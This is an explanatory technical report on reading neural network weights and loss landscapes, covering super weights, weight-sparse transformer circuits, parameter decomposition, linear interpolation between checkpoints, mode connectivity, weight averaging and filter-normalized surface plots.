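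Small changes to the task make the approach harder. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other operations in modular arithmetic have no known exact method to compare a network with. The useful measurement also changes with the operation. It is how few frequencies dominate the weights for addition, and whether the waves are mainly sines or mainly cosines for multiplication.

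One informal experiment tried to analyze a modular-addition network without using this knowledge. It applied singular value decomposition, a general-purpose method closely related to PCA, to the network's weights at several hundred moments in training. The first component may have been little more than the average of the weights, which the experimenter hadn't subtracted beforehand. Several of the other large components were hard to interpret, even though the experimenter knew how the finished network added.

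## Reading single weights in language models

Researchers have no waves or cosets to look for in a language model, so the most direct approach is to pick one weight and ask what it does.

Reading single weights fails in most models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The positions in the list are called channels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a model with 768 channels, four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One feed-forward matrix in this model connects the 768 channels to 3,072 neurons and has about 2.4 million weights. A heat map of it with one pixel per weight would fill a computer screen and look much like noise.

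Zooming in on the pixel for a single weight reveals little about what that weight does. Ordinary models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero, and because of superposition a channel usually carries parts of many features. One weight therefore takes part in many unrelated calculations, and some of its value may be interference. Neurons are easier to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders. But a neuron in the small model above has 768 incoming weights, and a label for the neuron does not explain any one of them.

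### Super weights

A few weights in dense models each have an obvious effect on the output. When Yu, Wang and colleagues set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), the model began to produce gibberish.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 percent | 5.67 |
| One super weight set to zero | 35.1 percent | 1,211 |
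| The 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2 percent | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its massive activation restored | 50.1 percent | 721 |

Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, so it would not have stood out in a heat map. Yu and colleagues found it by plotting activations from a single prompt. For each layer, they plotted the largest number entering and the largest number leaving the last matrix of the feed-forward block. Both plots had a spike in layer 2. Each output of a matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so when one input and one output are both very large, the weight that connects them probably accounts for most of the output. The input spike was at position 7003 and the output spike at position 3968, which gave the weight's column and row.

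The output spike is one of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues had described. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight feeds position 2533, one of the two positions where they had found spikes. Setting Llama-7B's super weight to zero shrank the model's massive activation by 75 percent and made common function words much more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent. With the super weight set to zero, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent.

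This weight helps to create a massive activation and keeps the probability of words like "the" low. That account is incomplete, since restoring the massive activation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The weight has nothing to do with any particular concept. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three such weights, and the most they found in one model was six.

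In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing weights at the positions Yu's team had published. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Zeroing weights in five other models had no measurable effect, but the researchers chose those weights by size, not by activation spikes, so these models may still have undiscovered super weights.

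They also trained models on school science questions while adjusting only the largest weights. Accuracy fell to chance, whereas adjusting 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 percent. They conclude that important weights are not necessarily useful to train. Since they again picked the weights by size, the result may be better evidence about large weights than about super weights.

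### Training a model with few weights

If single weights are unreadable because each does too many things, one remedy is to allow the model very few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. According to *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an essay about this approach, its big advantage is certainty that the connections are sparse and include no interference weights.

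The researchers then looked for the part of the model responsible for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark. They attached an on-off switch to every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a channel. A switched-off node was frozen at its average activation over the training text. Gradient descent then set the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible. The nodes left on formed the circuit, and the nonzero weights between them were its edges.

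At the same loss on a task, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely worsened performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient in this sense.

### Nine weights that close a quotation

In Python, a piece of text in quotation marks has to close with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the matching closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

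Two neurons in the first feed-forward block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it works as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign shows the type.

An attention head in layer 10 brings this information to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The query from that token is always the same positive number and the keys come from the quote detector, so the head attends mostly to the opening quotation mark. It copies the type neuron's output from there. A positive output raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single closing mark.

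We can therefore describe the function of each weight in the diagram, such as passing the detector's output to the head's key. No one can say nearly as much about a typical weight in a dense model. These descriptions are specific to this task, though. The circuit's four main parts (the two neurons, the channel for queries and keys, and the channel for copied values) have 41 edges in total, of which 9 belong to this circuit and 32 do not. When the researchers looked at ordinary training text, some of the nodes kept a single clear meaning and others did not.

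*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a visual browser for the feed-forward blocks of one of these models. It draws channels as vertical lines running into and out of a neuron, with labels written by a language model. Positive and negative activations need separate labels. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on the Python keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function name "sorted". Lin and colleagues warn that the work has not been fully validated and advise caution in using it for research.

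### A failure predicted from the weights

A more demanding test of a circuit diagram is whether it predicts something its makers did not already know. In one of the 20 tasks, the model must close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is higher.

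An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. The average is 0.2 for a simple list with one opening bracket among 5 tokens, and also for a nested list with two among 10. For a nested list with two among 100 tokens, the average is only 0.02. The circuit should therefore fail on long nested lists by closing them with one bracket instead of two.

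The unpruned sparse model also made this mistake, and its errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. The diagram implied that the opposite error was possible too, and an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list did raise the average and make the model predict two closing brackets. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable to long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way.

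This is some of the best evidence for reading weights, because the prediction came from the diagram and could have been wrong. But the work was slow. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

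If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both circuit size and predictions, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

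They therefore tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary.

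### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit that performs a task well may still not be how the model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that such models have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, even though there was no good reason for the model to contain a circuit for this task. The real version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

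Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. All the examples used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in those cases, so it must have worked differently from those circuits. In other circuits, a node separated questions from statements after pruning but not in the original model.

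A researcher on parameter decomposition, commenting on Drori's article, offers an explanation. In a large network, one can choose which nodes to remove so that the damage from different removals cancels out, and almost any small set of remaining nodes can then give the right answer.

Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao's team froze them at their averages. Drori now suspects that using averages would have given more faithful but much larger circuits. This criticism applies less to the bracket experiment, because the predicted failure occurred in the full model. Even a readable diagram deserves less trust if it has not been tested in this way.

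### Writing a rule for one weight

Each of these circuits belongs to a chosen task, and the same weight may do something different on other text. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim therefore asked whether a short program can correctly predict when a weight matters on any text, and they automated the search for such programs.

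The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large collection of text, and compared its predictions with those of the intact model to find where the weight made a difference. They gave the places with the largest differences to a language model, which wrote a rule as a short Python function. The function could use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. They collected 100 candidate rules for each weight.

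To score a rule, they keep the weight at zero except where the rule applies. If the rule is good, restoring the weight there should recover at least 75 percent of the performance lost by removing it. They then restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover no more than 25 percent. A rule may not apply to more than half of all tokens, because a rule that covered nearly everything would pass too easily. They repeat the scoring on text that was not used to write the rule.

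For one weight in Gao's Python model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it at all other tokens recovered none.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model of Python code | 15 percent |
| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | 9.6 percent |
| Drori's dense model of simple stories | 1.5 percent |
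| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4 percent |

The study's conference abstract gives higher figures, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, because it counts any weight whose rule passes on one sample of new text. Some rules pass by luck, particularly when the researchers can pick the best of 100, so the figures in the table also require the score to be reliably above what a weight without a valid rule would get. When the researchers scored the rules on ten separate samples, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights in the sparse models was stable across samples. In Pythia-70m only 47 percent was, so about half of the apparent differences in readability between its weights came from the choice of text.

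The gap between sparse and dense models seems reliable, and it appears in Drori's pair, which were trained on the same stories. The percentages are less reliable, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Rules about nearby tokens also cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the weights that failed may have a simple role that the test misses. Even so, most nonzero weights in the most readable model have no robust rule.

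### When a weight matters and what it computes

A rule of this kind predicts where a weight has an effect, but not what the effect is. Someone who knows that a weight matters at "import" and "from" still doesn't know which next words it makes more likely, or which other parts of the model it works through. Researchers do know part of what super weights do, but a rule for where they matter would be useless because they matter on almost any text.

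Still, rules for single weights can correct a label that is too simple. In the Python model, the rules for one neuron's nine nonzero incoming weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. The neuron's activation combines these cases into a single value and is active mainly on numbers, so someone looking only at the activation would naturally label it a "digit detector". Some rules also need to include context. One weight in the quotation circuit makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the string is still open. A rule that used the current token and the eight before it predicted well when this weight mattered, but no rule based on the current token alone could.

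It is easier to work out what weights compute if the model has a simpler kind of layer. With ReLU, the effect of a weight depends on whether its neuron is active, and therefore on the input. A neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and applies no other function. With two inputs, it might compute:

(2x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂²

The three numbers 2, 1 and −1 on the right describe the neuron completely for every input. For a whole layer, adding up the neurons' contributions gives a table for each output, with one number per pair of inputs. Standard matrix methods can then find the input patterns that raise or lower that output most. The table leaves nothing out, so if it is all zeros, the inputs have no influence on the output. The same conclusion can't be drawn from the empty picture of expanded weights for InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

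Many language models already use something close to this design. Their feed-forward blocks multiply two weighted sums, but first pass one of them through a curved function, which a bilinear layer omits. This simple description works for only one layer, because feeding one bilinear layer into another produces products of four inputs, and attention and normalization add steps that no such table covers. The numbers in the table also combine many stored weights, so reading them is not quite the same as reading a single weight.

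### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding larger pieces of a weight matrix that each do one thing, instead of interpreting individual entries. It works on ordinary dense models after training. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the output.

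There are endless ways to do this. For example, both of these sums give the same matrix:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) Both sums give the same weights, but one handles the two inputs separately and the other handles their sum and difference. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing.

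Bushnaq and colleagues aim for as few necessary subcomponents as possible on each piece of text. A second network learns to estimate, for each token, how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, removing the subcomponent partly or completely should leave the model's output unchanged. Training tests this with random combinations of removals and with an adversarial search for the most damaging combination. The search addresses the cancellation problem. If the effects of two subcomponents cancelled out, a test that always removed them together would wrongly treat both as unnecessary. In the linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers report that this search seemed important for finding the parts that affect the output.

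In the 67-million-parameter model, the method found about 10,000 active subcomponents, and an average of 205 were needed for any one token. Many have a recognizable role. For example, two in the attention part of one layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Subcomponents often span several attention heads, and a picture of one head would show only part of these.

The reconstruction is imperfect. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text. With all the subcomponents the loss was 2.72, but with only the necessary ones it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also had limited resistance to the adversarial search. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions differed from the original's, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and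 colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" after 160 steps, though they argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

These results don't settle whether the subcomponents are part of the model or artifacts of the method. The training objective has five parts, and the researchers say they are not confident they made the best choices. In some decompositions, a single subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was positive and the other when it was negative. The researchers added a penalty to discourage this. The penalty is sensible, but it also affects what the method finds.

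In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a different criterion and get different parts. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each part reads from and writes to only a few channels. They applied this to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and got circuits with fewer connections than the alternatives at equal accuracy. In their tests, the original version of Bushnaq's method did not reproduce the models closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a modified version. This suggests that the success of Bushnaq's method on one small model may not carry over easily, though they were testing a competitor to their own method.

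The best evidence that decomposition can find real parts comes from toy networks, where earlier versions of the method recovered mechanisms that were known in advance. Researchers don't have that knowledge of a language model, so they have to test the parts by intervening on the model. Bushnaq and colleagues used their subcomponents to hand-edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training worked better when the experimenter restricted it to one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

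## The loss along a straight line from the start to the end of training

A plot of the loss avoids the difficulty of interpreting weights one at a time, because every point on it measures a complete network. The simplest such plot needs only two checkpoints, one from before training and one from the end. If θ₀ stands for all the initial parameters and θ₁ for all the final ones, the points on the straight line between them are

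θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.25, every parameter is a quarter of the way from its initial value to its final one. One computes the loss of the network at 50 or 100 such points and plots it against α. Training itself usually takes a winding route, so it never visits most of the networks on the line.

### A smooth slope

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) introduced this plot in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*. They asked whether training has to get past obstacles such as local minima, where every small change raises the loss even though better parameters exist elsewhere. They examined seven models, including classifiers for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The loss generally fell smoothly along the line. They concluded that training succeeds because such tasks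 are "relatively easy to optimize".

Their smallest model has two weights and computes w₁·w₂·x. It should return 1 when x is 1, so its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and end at 1. The loss is 0.98 at the start, 0.49 halfway (where both weights are 0.55), and 0 at the end.

There were exceptions, such as the CIFAR-10 network, whose loss rose slightly near the start of the line. For one generative model, the line ran through a separate dip where the loss was high, but a further plot showed that training had gone around it. An appendix describes the opposite case, in which training met obstacles, such as a ravine, that were not on the line. A smooth loss curve along the line is therefore weak evidence that training followed a smooth route. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that they had studied only networks already known to perform well.

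### Plateaus and bumps

Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment on larger networks in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*. On MNIST, the loss again fell smoothly along the line. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, it stayed close to its initial value along most of the line and dropped only near the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the loss, measured at 100 points along the line, did not drop until the very end.

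Frankle also drew lines from later checkpoints to the final network. On CIFAR-10, a barrier (a rise in the loss along the line) appeared when the line began at step 16 of 62,560. On ImageNet, it appeared from about step 256 of 112,590. The barriers disappeared for lines that began much later in training. Lines from the very start may therefore lack a barrier only because an untrained network's loss is already so high that it has little room to rise.

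In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) found that a barrier often appears when training uses large step sizes, optimizers such as Adam that adjust the step size for each parameter, or batch normalization, which rescales activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Among their small image classifiers trained with batch normalization and ordinary gradient descent, none had a barrier at step sizes up to 0.1, but 83 percent did at a step size of 1. These networks still trained without much difficulty, which is direct evidence against treating a barrier as a sign of a hard task.

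Lucas and colleagues also plotted the loss along lines to a trained network from random starting points not used in its training. These plots looked much like the one from the real starting point, and the researchers took this as a sign that the pattern is a property of the loss as a whole. The comparison also serves as a control, suggesting that the plot contains little information about the route that training took.

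### The shape of the line and the accuracy of the network

A plot could still be useful if its shape predicted how good the final network would be. Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested this in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* by changing the data, starting weights, optimizer and architecture. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With the standard setup, the loss along the line had a plateau, and the trained network reached 92.2 percent accuracy on test images.

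| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | steady fall | higher |
| Use much less training data | steady fall | lower |
| Keep the step size fixed at 0.01 | plateau | higher than at fixed step sizes of 0.1 or 0.001 |

When only the weight decay changed, the shape of the loss along the line also did not track accuracy. With no weight decay, the loss had a barrier in some runs and fell steadily in others. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it fell steadily in every run. Accuracy was highest at 0.0005, where the loss had a plateau. Stronger weight decay kept the plateau but lowered the accuracy.

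Lucas and colleagues suggested that barriers become more likely when training moves the parameters a long way. The experiments with fixed step sizes did not fit this. The parameters moved furthest at a step size of 0.1, yet the loss fell steadily along the line. At 0.01 they moved less far, and the loss did not fall steadily.

Vlaar and Frankle then took ResNet-18 runs without weight decay and trained again from the top of the barrier, the point on the line where the loss was highest. These networks began with a higher loss than randomly initialized ones, but they trained faster and reached 91.12 percent accuracy, compared with 90.01 percent for the randomly initialized networks. The lines from these new starting points to the retrained networks had no barrier. Starting a little before the top gave 91.05 percent and starting a little after it gave 90.85 percent, so the benefit did not depend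 on starting exactly at the top. All of these points mix initial weights with trained ones, which may be why they all helped.

The 2014 claim was about how easily training lowers the loss, so test accuracy is an imperfect way to check it. Using less data, for instance, makes training easier but the final network worse. These experiments therefore mainly show that the loss along the line can't be used to judge the quality of a network.

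### How biases can cause a plateau

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the plateaus by how the network's output grows along the line, not by the difficulty of the task. An input passes through the weights of every layer, so their effects multiply. If the initial weights are small, the part of the output that depends on the input grows roughly as αʳ in a network with r layers. A bias in the last layer is added directly to the output, so its contribution grows as α.

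Suppose a trained network has ten layers. For a photograph of a cat, the weights put "cat" 10 points ahead of "dog", while the biases put "dog" 0.1 points ahead of "cat". At the end of the line, the answer is clearly "cat". Halfway along, at α = 0.5, the lead for "cat" from the weights is 10·0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01, and the lead for "dog" from the biases is 0.05, so the answer is "dog". It remains "dog" until α is about 0.6. The same happens for photographs of other classes, and the error stays at the level of guessing.

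The biases differ even though every class has the same number of examples. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, the class learned last ends up with the largest bias. The same happened in experiments with two or three classes of MNIST digits, though in other experiments the order sometimes differed.

Training networks without biases made the plateau in the error much shorter or removed it. The error plateau also became much shorter when the researchers changed only the plot, making the biases grow at the same rate as the effect of the weights while keeping the same networks at both ends. Neither change had much effect on the plateau in the loss. Their explanation for that plateau is simpler. αʳ stays close to zero for much of the line, so the network gives nearly the same output for every input. Deeper networks and smaller initial weights gave longer plateaus, as this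 explanation predicts.

Wang and colleagues also constructed two functions to show that the shape of the loss along the line need not match how hard the loss is to minimize. The first decreases smoothly along the line to its minimum, even though there is no known efficient method for finding that minimum. The second is easy to minimize but has a bump along the line.

Researchers still use the plot. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that the loss fell steadily along the line in all 60 trials with small networks trained to solve equations from physics. Given the counterexamples above, that result alone does not show that the equations were easy to solve.

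### Curved paths between trained networks

Researchers have also measured the loss along the straight line between two trained networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found a barrier there, and later researchers found very high ones. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two copies of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. In the middle of the line between them, the error reached 90 percent, no better than guessing. Results like this suggested that each trained network sits in an isolated valley of the loss.

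A barrier on the straight line between two solutions does not prove that every path between them has a barrier. In the two-weight model, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give a loss of zero, while their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) gives about 0.32. But the loss stays at zero along a curve that joins the two solutions and keeps w₁·w₂ equal to 1.

Garipov and colleagues found similar paths in large networks. They joined two trained networks by a path with a single bend, kept the ends fixed and trained the position of the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. The resulting paths had nearly constant loss and error. The networks along them were not just rescaled copies of the ends, because combining the predictions of one end with those of the network 40 percent of the way along was as accurate as combining the predictions of the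 two ends.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same conclusion in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from chemistry that bends a chain of points away from regions of high loss. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average test error was 8.5 percent at the ends of the path and 8.9 percent at its worst point. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the error of ResNet-56 rose from 30.3 to 32.4 percent.

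Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare neurons make such paths possible. If two networks differ only in the order of two neurons, gradually swapping those neurons can ruin the output. A spare third neuron can temporarily perform the function of one of them while that one changes.

These results showed that valleys once thought to be isolated are parts of a connected region of low loss, at least in the kinds of networks tested. The valleys had looked isolated because people had plotted the loss along the straight line between them, or on a flat slice that missed the connecting path.

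### When the straight line stays low

Some pairs of trained networks have no barrier even on the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when this happens in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They measured the height of a barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends. They trained one network for a while, made two copies and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order.

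When the copies split before training began, the line between the finished networks usually had a high barrier. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the barrier practically disappeared if the copies shared the first 3 percent of training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they had to share about 20 percent. Copies that split later spent less time training apart, but this did not explain the lower barrier in the smaller networks, where giving the copies a full training run after the split made no difference.

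Networks from unrelated starts can fail to line up just because their neurons are in a different order. In the network with nine numbers from the beginning of this report, swapping neurons A and B leaves the output unchanged, so both versions return 8 for the input (0, 3). Averaging the two versions' parameters gives both neurons weights of 0.5 and 0 and a bias of 0, and the output for the same input is then 0.

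According to *BUMP* (2026), Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2023 that reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can remove the barrier. Transformers allow more changes that don't affect the output, such as the compensating changes to the query and key matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these along with reordering to reduce or remove the barrier.

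### Averaging weights

The midpoint of the line between two networks is the average of their weights. If the loss is low there, the average is a usable network that takes no more compute to run than either original. This use of the plot has held up because it depends only on the loss along the line, which the plot measures directly. The plot does not directly test the conclusion that training was easy, because the route that training took lies almost entirely off the line. When three or more networks are averaged, the loss at their average must also be measured, because it can be high even if the loss is low along the line between each pair.

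A common method is to train several copies of one pre-trained model further with different settings, then average their weights. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, says companies often use this to produce their best models. It works partly because pre-training has already fixed each neuron's role, so these roles match across the copies.

Developers of language models also average checkpoints from a single training run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent gains from doing this while the step size stays constant. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that averages the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones, and was better than any of the six.

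How much averaging checkpoints helps depends on the stage of training. During the training of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaging recent checkpoints raised the mean score on 12 tests by 2 to 4 points while the step size was steady. The developers chose the best of three averages each time, which probably made the gain look slightly larger. The gain shrank once they began reducing the step size and had almost disappeared by the end of training, probably because smaller steps and averaging both reduce the random variation between checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found only small gains, mainly in German, from averaging after the step size had come down. Its developers took the results as evidence that training had ended in a stable region of low loss, but did not think averaging had decisively improved the model's abilities.

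## Surface plots of the loss around a trained network

A surface plot extends the line plot to two directions. It puts one trained network at the centre and shows the loss of the networks around it as height or contour lines. The best-known examples come from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017). One pair of pictures compares a 56-layer image classifier with and without skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. The surface looks smooth and bowl-shaped with skip connections and jagged without them.

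### Two random directions

The height of the surface at each point is

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

where L is the loss and θ* the parameters of the trained network. The directions δ and η are lists of random numbers, one for each parameter. The computer evaluates the loss for a grid of values of α and β. A grid of 51 by 51 points takes 2,601 evaluations, each of which ideally uses the whole training set.

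Rescaling makes such plots hard to compare, because the same function looks steeper when its weights are small. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the random direction filter by filter:

dᵢⱼ → (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖

Here dᵢⱼ is the part of the direction that belongs to filter j in layer i, θᵢⱼ is the filter itself, and ‖·‖ is the norm, or length. After this step, called filter normalization, α = 0.1 moves every filter by a tenth of its length.

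Filter normalization cancels the rescaling of a whole layer, and it also cancels the rescaling of a single filter if the network uses batch normalization. It does not fully cancel the rescaling of one neuron in a plain ReLU network. In the network with nine numbers, rescaling neuron A reduced its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1. That weight is in the same filter as B's outgoing weight of 2, so the filter's length hardly changes, and a normalized step can still change the 0.1 weight by much more than its own size.

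Unadjusted plots can badly mislead. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 examples and again with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two results. The small-batch network lay in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a narrow one. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, the small-batch network had the narrower valley, although it still did better on test images. Training with small batches takes more steps per pass through the data, so weight decay had shrunk the small-batch weights further, and small weights make a valley look narrow. In the filter-normalized plots, the large-batch network was slightly sharper both with and without weight decay.

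### Depth and skip connections

Skip connections made little visible difference at 20 layers but mattered more in deeper networks. Without them, the 56-layer surface had large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the centre, and the 110-layer surface was steep in every direction plotted. The contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same shape and width for 20 and 110 layers when the networks had skip connections. Giving each layer two to eight times as many filters also made the surfaces smoother. Networks with flatter surfaces consistently had lower test error.

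Li and colleagues suggested that the plots explain why very deep networks without skip connections are so hard to train. An untrained network typically has a loss below 2.5. The smooth basins rise to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside one. The basins of deep networks without skip connections are shallower, and training may start in the chaotic region outside. A 156-layer network without skip connections did not train at all, which fits this account. But the plots are only indirect evidence, because the untrained network does not lie on a random slice through the trained one.

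A later check makes the jagged surfaces look less important. Li, Li and Zhan (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, checked the original code and found that it plots these losses on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a few very large values (up to about 100,000 in one of their own plots) make the rest of the surface look flat. Their 110-layer network without skip connections classified 10.09 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing gives 10 percent, so it could hardly be called a trained network. The 56-layer version reached 87.01 percent, and nearly all the chaotic parts of its surface had a higher loss than random guessing. When they zoomed out without adding grid points, even this surface looked smooth, probably because the points were then too far apart to show the fluctuations.

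They conclude that chaotic regions of this kind are hardly worth studying. That seems right for a finished network, but it is less clear for the start of training, when the loss is close to what guessing would give.

### Curvature and saddle points

The curvature of the loss in a given direction is the rate at which the slope changes along it. It is positive where the loss bends upwards, as in a bowl, and negative where it bends downwards, as on a hilltop. The curvature in any direction can be computed from the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions at right angles to each other, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them, the largest of which is called the sharpness.

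A point where the gradient is zero is a minimum if all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

The two-weight model from the previous section, with loss (1 − w₁w₂)², has a saddle point where both weights are zero. The Hessian there is [0 −2; −2 0], with eigenvalues 2 and −2. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.98, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 1.02. Changing only one of them leaves the loss at exactly 1. A one-dimensional slice through this point can therefore show a hilltop, a valley or a flat line, depending on its direction.

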